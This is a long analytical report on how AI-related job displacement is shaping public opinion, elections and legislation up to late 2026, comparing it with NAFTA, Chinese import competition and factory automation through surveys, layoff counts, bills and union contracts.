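Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*) tested whether a politician could mobilize voters by talking about AI and automation. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Among the about 3,300 who read no political statement, two-thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene, and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. These answers suggested that the issue had a lot of potential to mobilize voters.

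The others read one of three statements by an invented politician. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced one described the future as uncertain and promised to do both. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing. They could then choose among three Change.org petitions that matched the statements, or choose none.

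The table shows how much each statement changed people's responses, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |

All three statements influenced opinions, but none made people more willing to sign a petition, and two made them less willing. The decline came from people who had initially expressed no clear view about AI's effect on jobs. Optimists who read a statement tended to switch from the optimistic petition to the balanced one or to sign neither. The statements generally weakened people's existing beliefs. Those who still wanted to sign a petition after reading the optimistic or balanced statement were more likely to choose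 the balanced one.

Battiston and colleagues think parties had said so little about AI because talking about it seemed to move people toward the middle, while parties look for issues that excite their supporters and divide them from their opponents. A party also can't easily tell whose support it would gain, because nobody knows who the long-term winners and losers will be. The result is similar to what happened with industrial robots, which reduced turnout in the places that adopted them.

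The study's title, which says that politicizing AI "reduces mobilization potential", overstates the evidence about politicians who attack AI. The pessimistic statement, the closest to what such a politician would say, did not discourage people from signing, and it increased demand for government action more than the other two statements did. A candidate running against AI could therefore gain agreement without gaining active supporters, which might still help in an election.

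The statements also made some groups more polarized, including people who were not in work, education or training and people whose occupations were highly exposed to AI. Both groups would matter more if AI caused mass layoffs. A moderate response from a mostly employed public is weak evidence that displaced workers would also respond moderately.

When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, they found no remaining effects on policy preferences. A real campaign would repeat its message, so one reading of a short text is a poor guide to a campaign's long-term effects.

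### What workers expect from AI and value in their jobs

*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Western Europe, finds that people in occupations highly exposed to AI tend to expect it to raise their earnings and improve their job prospects by making them more productive. They are less likely than others to support redistribution, left-wing parties or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Workers exposed to industrial robots, by contrast, were more likely to support the radical right.

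An experiment in Britain reached a different result about what such people want from government. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied 1,041 working-age adults and had some of them use generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk of losing their jobs and liked the technology more, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. This is better evidence about cause and effect than a comparison of occupations, since people in exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, but it measures a reaction to a brief experience. Most people in both studies also still have their jobs, and their optimism could disappear quickly if their employers began using AI to replace them.

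Replacing lost pay may not satisfy everyone. In *What is Work For?* (2026), Julian Jacobs of Oxford University and Google DeepMind analyzes a Google DeepMind-supported survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a quarter of workers valued their jobs mainly for pay and benefits, a third for the work itself, 23 percent for the company of other people and 17 percent for the status. These motives were spread evenly across income levels and between office and manual jobs.

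Most workers said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. People who thought AI was more likely to automate their jobs would leave for slightly less, by two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation increase in perceived threat.

Workers who cared mainly about pay had the most negative view of AI's political effects overall. But expecting AI to harm jobs in one's own industry was more closely tied to political pessimism among workers who valued their work for other reasons. These workers were also more likely to consider the political system "rigged" if they expected such harm. Jacobs argues that a basic income might be necessary after mass displacement but would not be enough.

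That conclusion is plausible, but the survey asked people to imagine leaving a job voluntarily. Someone who would turn down an offer of 120 percent of their current salary might accept 80 percent after a layoff. A pessimistic person might also believe that AI will damage their industry and that politics is rigged, without either belief causing the other.

### Hypothetical layoffs and the wording of questions

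The petitions in Battiston and colleagues' survey offer a rare check on whether people do what they say they will. Almost 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign one, but about 3 percent signed on the website, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. Putting the link at the end of the survey probably reduced signatures, and some people may have worried about signing publicly. Even so, the gap is a reason to treat the share of people who say they will act as an upper limit on the share who do.

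Hypothetical questions can also understate how strongly people would react, because respondents do not lose a paycheck or a house when they read that customer service jobs will fall by 25 percent. A survey scenario also does not reproduce the experience of the voters who turned on the Democrats after NAFTA, who had watched a long public fight over the law and, in many cases, later saw local factories close.

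Poll results also depend on whether people with no opinion are counted. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 71 percent of Americans said AI development was moving too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 2 percent said it was too slow. In a YouGov poll that July, the figures were 63, 24 and 2 percent. The drop from 71 to 63 percent apparently arose because the July poll counted people who had no opinion, since its answers add up to only 89 percent and the May answers add up to 100. Without those people, the July figures are 71, 27 and 2 percent, the same as in May.

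Changes in question wording can create a trend in survey results over many years. In Latin American surveys, fear of losing jobs to AI peaked in 2018, before generative AI was widely available. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) attributes the peak partly to changes in how the question was framed and partly to heavy media coverage.

The greatest weakness of the experiment by Magistro and colleagues is probably its date, November 2023. ChatGPT had been available for a year, and few companies had announced that AI was replacing their employees. When the researchers wrote about the results in October 2025, they could point to cuts at IBM and Salesforce. The comparison between AI and offshoring may still hold, because it depends on how people feel about machines and foreigners, but the findings on political party are more likely to be out of date.

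### Opinion in late 2026

In August 2023, three months before the experiment, 22 percent of workers told Gallup (2023) they worried that technology would make their job obsolete, compared with 7 percent who worried that their company would move jobs overseas. People could evidently fear technology more than offshoring and still resent it less. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that concern about technology had reached 27 percent, up seven points in a year. That is only five points above the 2023 figure, which came from 491 workers and has a margin of error of about four points.

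Young adults have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs in general. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) compares two Pew Research Center surveys that asked whether AI would lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years. The share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought so rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in June 2026, while the share of those 65 and over rose from 58 to 63 percent. Gen Z was also the most pessimistic generation about AI and jobs in a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026).

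The parties' views have changed more. Democrats were the more accepting party in the 2023 experiment, but in September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC later that month found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

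The questions differ, since someone can worry about losing control of AI without objecting to the layoffs in a scenario. But the change is large, and Donald Trump is a likely reason. As president, he has championed AI and opposed calls to slow it down, which gives Democrats reason to distrust it and Republicans to defend it. The partisan divide Borwein and colleagues measured may therefore reflect the politics of 2023 more than any lasting difference in what the two parties' voters want.

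Protecting workers still has support in both parties. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it should be an extremely or very important priority for the government's AI policy, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) quote Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main concern about AI is the loss of jobs, including his own. He imagines self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock. But respondents did not have to choose between retraining, taxes on automation and immigration limits, the choice that divided the parties in the earlier surveys.

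Despite this concern, AI still ranked only 29th among Americans' most important issues by the spring, according to a survey by the pollster David Shor cited in Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026). The post points out that Americans have disliked social media for a decade without much political action.

Neither party has an advantage if AI becomes more important to voters. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. After NAFTA, the Democrats suffered because opponents of imports had counted on them for protection. Few voters now count on either party to protect them from AI, so it is much harder to predict whether displaced workers would punish the Democrats or the Republicans.

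## AI in American elections and legislation, 2023 to 2026

Researchers first asked Americans about AI layoffs in 2023, when hardly any had happened. By December 2026, employers had blamed AI for more than 200,000 job cuts, and voters were asking candidates about it. But their clearest votes so far have been against data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The first state laws on AI layoffs require companies to report them but don't prevent them or compensate the people who lose their jobs.

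### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

The best-known count of job cuts attributed to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help the people they lay off. It tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. A Chinese summary of the firm's figures, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), gives a total of 214,218 since the firm began tracking AI as a reason in 2023.

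AI's share of all announced job cuts rose from about 5 percent to 21 percent, partly because employers cut fewer jobs for other reasons. Total announced cuts fell 41 percent from the year before, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*).

The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. In May employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts, 40 percent of that month's total and a record, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). They cited it for 1,265 cuts, or 3 percent, in October and 20,992, or 28 percent, in November. AI's ability to replace workers can't have changed that much in a few months, so the swings probably come from a few large companies' announcements. Many of the announced cuts also haven't happened yet. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by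 2030.

Employers have announced AI job cuts in 2026 at about the same pace as the estimated factory job losses to Chinese imports from 2000 to 2007, roughly 140,000 a year. But the China estimate is a net fall in factory employment, while the AI figure is a total of announced cuts, including some that companies won't carry out and some affecting workers who will quickly find similar jobs. Unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026, which is hard to reconcile with mass displacement.

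### The dispute over AI's share

Companies have reasons to blame AI for job cuts whether or not it replaced anyone. Executives can sound modern to investors by attributing cuts to AI rather than to falling sales. Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, quotes Kate Fortmueller of Georgia State University, who studies film and television workers and thinks chief executives often use AI as a "convenient boogey-man". Cameron also cites Goldman Sachs economists, who say no wave of AI layoffs has arrived yet but expect AI to displace more people after 2027. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), an October article in the trade magazine Human Resources Director, likewise argued that labor data did not support employers' explanations.

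New York's layoff notices provide a check on what companies say publicly about AI. Larger employers must warn the state before a mass layoff, and since 2025 the form has included a checkbox for whether AI is a reason. Giella reports that no employer cited AI in the first year. Either AI caused very few of New York's mass layoffs, or companies that credit AI in front of investors prefer not to mention it to regulators. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The form is therefore weak evidence that AI has eliminated few jobs, but it shows that the national count of AI job losses depends heavily on whom employers are reporting to.

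Layoff counts also exclude jobs that companies never fill. If 100 people leave an insurance company's offices each year and it replaces only 60 because AI does the rest of the work, it eliminates 40 jobs a year without laying anyone off. Goldman's economists expect the labor market to remain "low-hire, low-fire" through 2027. Research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests that AI has already made some companies less willing to hire for entry-level office jobs. This would repeat the pattern in factories exposed to Chinese imports, where much of the decline in employment came from young people who were never hired. However, the hiring plans that Challenger tracks were up 36 percent in 2026, so employers have not stopped hiring in general.

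Employers may exaggerate how many layoffs AI has caused while AI eliminates more jobs than their announcements suggest. For elections, the number of people who know they lost a job to AI matters more, and it is probably still small, because someone who never got an interview rarely knows whether AI was the reason.

### AI job ads and the 2024 presidential vote

*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) found that AI adoption helped Democrats. The study compared the 2020 and 2024 presidential votes in 2,715 counties and measured adoption by how many job advertisements asked for AI skills.

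For each occupation in a county, they calculated how much the share of ads mentioning AI skills had risen. They then weighted the occupations by how many of the county's workers had held them in about 2009:

AI shockᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ × ΔAᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is the share of county i's workers in occupation j, and ΔAᵢⱼ is the rise in the share of local ads for that occupation that mention AI. If 10 percent of a county's workers are accountants, the share of accounting ads that mention AI rises from 1 to 2 percent, and nothing else changes, the shock is 0.10 × 1, or 0.1 percentage points. That is also about one standard deviation.

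A shock of that size raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points, an estimate 5.5 times its standard error, and made a Democratic majority in the county 6.4 points more likely. Kamala Harris carried no county that Donald Trump had won in 2020, so the second result must mean that Democrats held on to more counties where AI hiring had grown.

Antoniades and colleagues think AI hiring raised the Democratic share in two ways. In Republican strongholds, where the share rose by about 5 points, moderate voters rewarded the party in power for a good job market. A large election survey supports this explanation. Where AI hiring grew, moderates and independents became more favorable to Joe Biden, were less likely to be unemployed and thought better of the economy. In Democratic strongholds, the Democratic share rose by only about 2 points. The share of residents with university degrees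 also rose there, so AI jobs may have attracted people who already voted Democratic.

The effect is suspiciously large. A 0.1-point rise means one more AI job ad in every thousand, and it is hard to see how so few jobs could move 3.4 percent of the vote. AI job ads are probably also more common in counties that were thriving for other reasons. The researchers adjust for education, unemployment, the pandemic and earlier shocks from imports and robots, and they find no such effect between 2016 and 2020, before companies had widely adopted AI. That makes a long-standing trend less likely, but it doesn't rule out a change after 2020, such as graduates moving to pleasant places where they could work from home.

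The design is also weaker than those used to study Chinese imports, because it uses local rather than national changes in job ads. Educated newcomers to a county could therefore raise both its number of AI job ads and its Democratic vote.

The measure can also rise when nobody is hiring more people. If a company cuts its job ads from 1,000 to 500 but keeps its one ad for an AI job, AI's share of its ads doubles. The researchers read a higher share as greater demand for labor, which was probably right in most places between 2020 and 2024, given the survey results. In a downturn, however, the share could rise as people lost their jobs.

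For these reasons, the study is best read as a test of how voters respond to an AI boom. Antoniades and colleagues make the same point, and they expect voters to punish incumbents if AI worsens local job markets. Democrats held the White House in 2024, so it is also hard to distinguish a reward for the incumbent party from a lasting gain for the left. The 2026 elections, with a Republican president, could help distinguish the two. If voters reward whoever is in power, places with growing AI hiring should have moved toward the Republicans.

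### The 2026 midterms

Tom Perriello, who represented Martinsville and the surrounding part of Virginia in Congress from 2009 to 2011, ran for Congress again in 2026. He says he planned to talk about groceries, health care and rent for the first few months and not mention AI. In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, Perriello (2026) writes that voters asked him about AI at every event in his first week. Many of the questions came from parents, so they were probably not all about layoffs. Perriello had also been looking for excuses to talk about AI for years, so he was more likely than most candidates to notice such questions.

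Politicians in both parties have predicted large job losses. Bernie Sanders released a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, says experts expect AI to raise unemployment to as much as 10 to 20 percent within five years. The losses they predict are far larger than the layoffs so far. Ross Perot's 1992 warnings about Mexico also came before the losses, and they reached many people because he was running for president.

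Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but the available evidence does not show that AI caused the result. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War, and voters had many other complaints, especially about prices. To show that AI mattered, researchers would have to compare places or people more affected by it with those less affected, as the studies of trade did, and those studies took years to complete.

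Local votes on data centers are better evidence because voters decide a single question. According to J.P. Morgan Asset Management figures cited by Cameron, 40 of 41 local ballot measures involving data centers went against development. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at the bank, wrote that "the AI buildout was on the ballot this year, and it lost". Some candidates who had supported data centers also struggled.

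The 41 places were not typical of the country, because measures like these usually reach a ballot where opponents have already organized. The count of 40 to 1 is therefore better evidence of how well opponents did in those places than of how a national vote would go. Aliaga adds that earlier efforts to slow construction were either temporary or made little progress. Even so, these votes directly affected the companies, unlike an opinion poll.

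### Electricity bills or jobs

Opposition to data centers may have little to do with employment. Residents complain about how much electricity, water and land the buildings use. Cameron describes the issue as a proxy for wider worries about the cost of living, but also says that fears about jobs contribute to opposition to AI in general.

Opposition to data centers seems likely to come mostly from concern about local costs. Electricity bills are a much clearer reason to vote against a data center than fear of losing a job to AI. An insurance clerk in Ohio can lose her job to software running in Texas, and a town that turns a data center away also gives up the construction work.

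But people who fear AI for other reasons have few ways to vote against it. Voters don't get to decide whether a bank may replace its customer service staff, but a county can refuse a building permit for a data center. Workers threatened by robots similarly ended up supporting tariffs and immigration limits, which politicians were offering them. Opposing a data center could serve the same purpose for voters anxious about AI, and they can cite electricity costs, an argument that neighbors with secure jobs will accept.

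Comparing the places that voted could show whether electricity bills or jobs drove the opposition. If it was bills, opposition should have been strongest where electricity prices had risen most, whereas concern about jobs should have made it stronger among people in occupations that AI can do, regardless of local electricity prices. A count of ballot measures can't distinguish between these explanations.

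Whatever the motive, blocking enough data centers could slow job losses by making computing scarcer and more expensive. Cameron summarizes scenarios by the economists Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek, including one in which AI displaces workers widely and another in which regulation and public skepticism slow its adoption and keep the effects manageable. The local votes are a small step toward the second scenario, but they would have to spread much further to matter because companies can build elsewhere.

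### Preemption as "the new Nafta"

Perriello draws the most explicit comparison with trade. He calls preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, "the new Nafta" in the eyes of working people. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but Trump kept pressing for national rules to replace the states'.

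The comparison is partly persuasive politically. Democrats began losing support over NAFTA before most of the job losses occurred, because the fight in Congress had been so public. AI has so far reached workplaces through thousands of separate company purchases, so the public has had no vote in Congress to be angry about. It would have one if Congress voted to stop states from regulating AI.

The economic comparison is weaker, because NAFTA removed tariffs that had kept some factories open, while the state laws on AI and jobs mostly require companies to report what they are doing. Overriding those laws would put few people out of work now, though it could prevent states from passing stronger ones later. Preemption might not cover rules about layoff notices, depending on how Congress wrote it.

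### Enacted laws and proposed ones

By December 2026, the measures that had become law asked much less of employers than the ones politicians had proposed.

| Measure | Status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff form | In force since 2025 | Asks employers whether AI is a reason for a mass layoff |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | Adds AI to layoff notices and requires employers to tell applicants when they use it |
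| California SB 951 | Signed September 2026 | Adds details about AI to layoff notices |
| California SB 947 | Signed September 2026 | Bars employers from firing or disciplining people by automated system alone |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Federal bill | Would make companies report AI layoffs to the Labor Department |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Federal bill | Would extend unemployment benefits and pay workers while they retrain |
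| Data center tax package | Federal draft | Would tax data center operators and end some of their tax breaks |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Federal bill | Would tax technology companies to pay for training and a safety net |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Federal bill | Would halt construction of new AI data centers |

None of the enacted laws pays displaced workers or stops a company from replacing workers with AI. SB 947 comes closest to limiting AI, but it covers only systems that decide whom to fire. A company can still fire 500 people and have software do their work if a person makes the decision.

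Legislators may reasonably want information before acting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its bill analysis, *SB 951* (2026), that policymakers lack reliable data on when, where and how AI contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes. Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered state agencies in May to study the question. The law firm Duane Morris (2026) says the order created no immediate duties for private employers.

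### How California's layoff law shrank

SB 951 began as a much stronger bill. An early version, according to a summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), would have required employers to give 90 days' notice before technology displaced 25 workers or a quarter of their workforce, whichever was less. At companies with more than 100 workers, the people affected would have had the first chance to bid for other jobs there. Employers could not have fired affected workers during the notice period without good cause, and those that failed to give notice would have owed them back pay.

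The Legislature first reduced the notice from 90 days to 60. Later versions dropped the back pay, then the right to bid for other jobs. A requirement that companies tell the state when they stopped hiring for a type of job because of AI lasted longer, but it was gone from the version Newsom signed. The signed law adds to the 60-day notices that California already required before mass layoffs. If AI is a substantial cause, the employer must say which job functions it will automate. The state will publish summaries every quarter and report on AI and hiring by 2028. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), written by a law firm for employers, points out that the law does not change which layoffs need a notice or the penalties for failing to give one.

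The dropped hiring notice was probably the most useful part for measuring AI's effects, since companies can shrink for years without a mass layoff. Without it, the state is left collecting data on the most visible kind of job loss.

The bill passed the Assembly 56 to 15, according to LegiScan's *CA SB951* (2026). Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and possible penalties, while the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored it, declared victory. The same division between owners and workers made industrial robots hard to restrict. An insurer that saves money with AI has no reason to support such a bill, and even in California, where unions are strong, employers' objections seem to have shaped the result.

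### Bills in Congress

Hawley introduced the bipartisan layoff reporting bill in the Senate with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and two Democrats and a Republican introduced a version in the House in June 2026. The bill would extend disclosure nationwide and to federal agencies. It would probably have the same problem as New York's form, since companies would still decide what counts as an AI layoff.

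Most sponsors of proposals to compensate workers are Democrats. In October 2026 Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) with Chuck Schumer and two other Democrats. The draft would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, according to Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026). A "jobseeker's allowance" would cover gig workers and others outside the normal system.

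These parts of the bill help people regardless of why they lost their jobs, which avoids the investigations that delayed Trade Adjustment Assistance. However, the 8.5 percent threshold is more than twice the unemployment rate in November 2026. AI could displace many office workers, especially in some cities, without bringing national unemployment close to that threshold.

The bill's other main program, Transition Wages, is for people displaced by technology. According to Blake, they could receive up to 26 more weeks of pay while retraining, though a Roll Call report that Blake cites puts the limit at two years. Someone would have to decide who had lost a job to technology, which would again raise the problem of proving the cause.

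Wyden would pay for help to workers by taxing data center operators and withdrawing tax breaks for research, equipment and building in poor areas, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The tax would fall on data centers rather than on the companies that lay people off. This has a political advantage because it connects fear of future job loss to data centers, which many voters already dislike. It is less clear that the tax would raise enough, since the need for money would be greatest if AI displaced many people, and companies might have moved their data centers abroad by then.

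Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, has proposed a tax on technology companies to pay for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, supports the proposal and is quoted in his office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) as saying "We can't leave workers behind — as we have in the past". The president of the Teamsters union also supports it. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) notes that many of the bills in Congress center on training, which has a modest record in earlier American programs.

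The most restrictive proposal is a March 2026 bill from Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt construction of new AI data centers. Like a tariff, it is a form of protection. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, so the compensation bills will at least get a hearing, but Trump can veto them.

### Limits that unions won

Some unions have won limits on AI by contract that no legislature has enacted. In 2023 Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days and its actors for 118. The writers' contract barred studios from treating AI text as a writer's work or forcing writers to use AI, and it set a minimum number of writers for many television shows. The actors' contract required consent and payment before a studio could use a digital copy of a performer. Neither contract banned AI for other tasks, but a studio could not simply replace a credited writer with a program.

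Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts shut the ports for three days in October 2024 and reached an agreement the following January that bars fully automated equipment through 2030. Employers may introduce some new machinery if they protect jobs. The machines are mostly cranes and vehicles rather than chatbots, but the agreement shows that American workers can still restrict labor-saving technology when a strike would be expensive enough.

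In December 2024, President-elect Trump sided with the dockworkers, arguing that the foreign companies that profit from American ports should employ Americans instead of buying machines. His argument fits the experiments in which people were more willing to restrict foreign machines than American ones. That distinction may help explain why Trump, who champions American AI companies, supported a limit on automation at the docks.

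Contracts like these protect few people. Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union, and most office workers whose jobs AI could do have no union contract. The limits also expire with the contracts. Hollywood's ran for three years, so the unions had to bargain over AI again in 2026, when the technology was far more capable and studios had more to gain from using it.

### How politicians in 33 countries discuss AI and work

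American legislators are unusual in how much they propose to compensate workers. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including the US House. They used a language model to find the 5,317 that connected AI with work and to classify what each speaker wanted done. The model's labels matched a human reader's 97.8 percent of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work.

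| Response to AI's effects on work | Share of responses mentioned |
|---|---|
| Investment and faster adoption | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation | 2.3% |

Compensation came up only about 125 times, even though the category includes unemployment insurance, basic income and shorter working hours. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that too few people have lost jobs to AI to demand it. Another possible reason is the generous benefits that many of these countries already have. A Danish politician, whose constituents can draw unemployment insurance for two years, has less need than Wyden to propose a longer program.

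The shares also overstate how common regulation of jobs was, because copyright and the protection of creative work made up 36 percent of the regulation category, compared with 27 percent for safeguards against displacement. Speeches about AI and work remained rare, rising from roughly 0.2 percent of all speeches in 2023 to 0.6 percent in early 2026.

Parties differed most over whether AI was a threat. Radical left politicians called it one in about nine in ten of their speeches that took a clear view, and their parties mainly wanted restrictions. Conservatives, liberals and Christian democrats mostly described AI as an opportunity. Social democrats were evenly split between the two views but still leaned toward investment. Parties in government were more favorable to AI than parties in opposition.

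Radical-right parties sounded much like conservatives, calling AI an opportunity in more than 80 percent of such speeches. They talked about national competitiveness rather than warning about AI, even though European workers exposed to industrial robots had moved toward them. If AI layoffs grow, these parties could change their position quickly, or blame immigrants for the job losses while continuing to support the technology. Parliamentary speeches can't show which they would do, because by April 2026 few politicians anywhere had faced many constituents who had lost their jobs to AI.

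## How far the trade precedent fits AI

The American evidence on trade and robots covers several decades, while the evidence on AI and jobs covers about three years. The table compares the cases and describes AI as of December 2026.

| | NAFTA | China shock | Factory automation | AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who lost | Workers making clothing, textiles and other goods that tariffs had protected | Factory workers, mostly without degrees | Factory workers, especially those with little schooling | Few confirmed losses; office workers are the most exposed |
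| Where | Factory counties, many in the South | Factory towns in the South and Midwest | Manufacturing areas | Wherever there is office work, especially Democratic cities |
| How fast | Mostly within six years | Over a decade or more | Gradually, since the 1970s | Unknown |
| Whom people blamed | Mexico and the Democrats who backed the agreement | China and trade agreements | Often foreigners | No settled target |
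| How votes moved | Up to five points toward Republicans | Early Democratic gains in House races, then more Republican seats | Lower turnout, some gains for Trump | No measured reaction to job losses |
| What policy followed | A new agreement 26 years later | Tariffs from 2018 | Almost none | Layoff reporting and local limits on data centers |

These histories don't support a single prediction. Voters turned against the Democrats over NAFTA almost immediately, took years to react to Chinese imports, and put little pressure on politicians to restrict robots. AI resembles robots because employers choose to buy it, and it resembles NAFTA because people were arguing about it before most of the expected job losses. But the workers AI threatens are unlike those in any of the earlier cases.

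### Exposure to Chinese imports and to AI

In 2026 the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, compared the workers most exposed to the China shock with those most exposed to AI. It concluded that AI is likely to do much less damage.

EIG measured American workers' exposure to Chinese imports by how much those imports rose in each worker's industry from 1991 to 2007, as a share of the industry's output. It found that 82 percent of workers had no exposure and 14 percent had a modest amount. The remaining workers, about 5 percent or 6 million people, were in industries where imports rose by at least 15 percentage points. The rise was 70 points in toys and sporting goods and 77 in footwear.

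EIG measured exposure to AI using ratings from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Human experts and an early version of GPT-4 rated each task on whether AI, possibly with extra software, could at least halve the time it takes. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that meet this standard. Nobody knows what share would put a job at risk, so EIG tried several cutoffs. Less than 1 percent of workers are in occupations where 90 percent of tasks meet the standard, but 27 percent are in occupations where at least half do.

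| | Most exposed to China | Exposed to AI in at least half of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | About 5% | 27% |
| High school education or less | More than half | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| In the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |

Americans in general were better educated in 2022 than in 1991, but the gap remains when EIG compares each group with other workers of its own time. At the strictest cutoff, nearly two-thirds of the workers exposed to AI are in the top third of earners.

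Well-paid workers fared much better in the China shock than others. Over 16 years, low-wage workers in exposed factories lost about 1.2 years' worth of their initial pay compared with similar workers in less exposed industries, or $36,000 for someone who started at $30,000 a year. The best-paid third lost almost nothing. They moved early to other companies and industries, while low-wage workers tended to stay until a mass layoff.

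AI exposure is also spread much more evenly across the country than exposure to Chinese imports was. The ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone, while the ten most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average. American employers eliminate about 30 million jobs a year through layoffs and closures even outside recessions, so EIG argues that the economy could easily have absorbed the losses from Chinese imports if they had been spread evenly.

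### Weaknesses in the reassuring comparison

The first difficulty is that workers exposed to AI do not necessarily lose their jobs. Suppose 100 clerks divide their time equally among ten tasks, and AI halves the time needed for five of them. The company can do the same work with 75 clerks. If lower prices bring in a third more business, it needs all 100 again. If AI can do the five tasks alone, the company needs only 50 clerks for the original amount of work. EIG acknowledges that exposure may not lead to displacement, and the connection looks weak so far. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, unemployment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022, no faster than in the least exposed.

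The AI ratings are also dated, since they reflect what an early GPT-4 could do. Current systems can surely speed up some tasks that it could not, which would move more occupations past the 50 percent cutoff. The true figure could already be higher than the 27 percent in what EIG calls its most aggressive scenario.

More importantly, the best-paid factory workers escaped the China shock because most of the economy was unaffected. An accountant at a furniture company could move to a hospital. If AI does the accounting, both employers need fewer accountants, and nearby occupations such as financial analysis may be shrinking too. The accountant could retrain as a nurse, but that takes years. EIG is right that professionals have transferable skills, but those skills help less if AI can also do the jobs they transfer to.

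In a mid-2026 survey of economists by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, 57 percent expected downward pressure on the wages of college-educated workers over the next year, compared with 34 percent for workers without degrees. Graduates were resilient in earlier shocks partly because employers wanted more of them.

The comparison of places depends heavily on the size of the shock. If 5 percent of workers in the average zone were highly exposed to Chinese imports, about 29 percent were in the ten worst-hit zones. By the broadest measure of AI exposure, about 27 percent of workers in the average zone are exposed. An AI shock on that scale would leave an ordinary place about as exposed as the worst-hit factory towns were. Each exposed worker might face less danger from AI than from Chinese imports, but the even spread of AI exposure is reassuring only if total exposure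 is fairly small.

EIG considers it unlikely that AI will displace many people quickly, because replacing millions of workers would require a great deal of computing hardware, which takes years to build. If the losses did come, rapid economic growth would accompany them. The Federal Reserve could also cut interest rates, which helps more against a national slump than against the collapse of a few towns.

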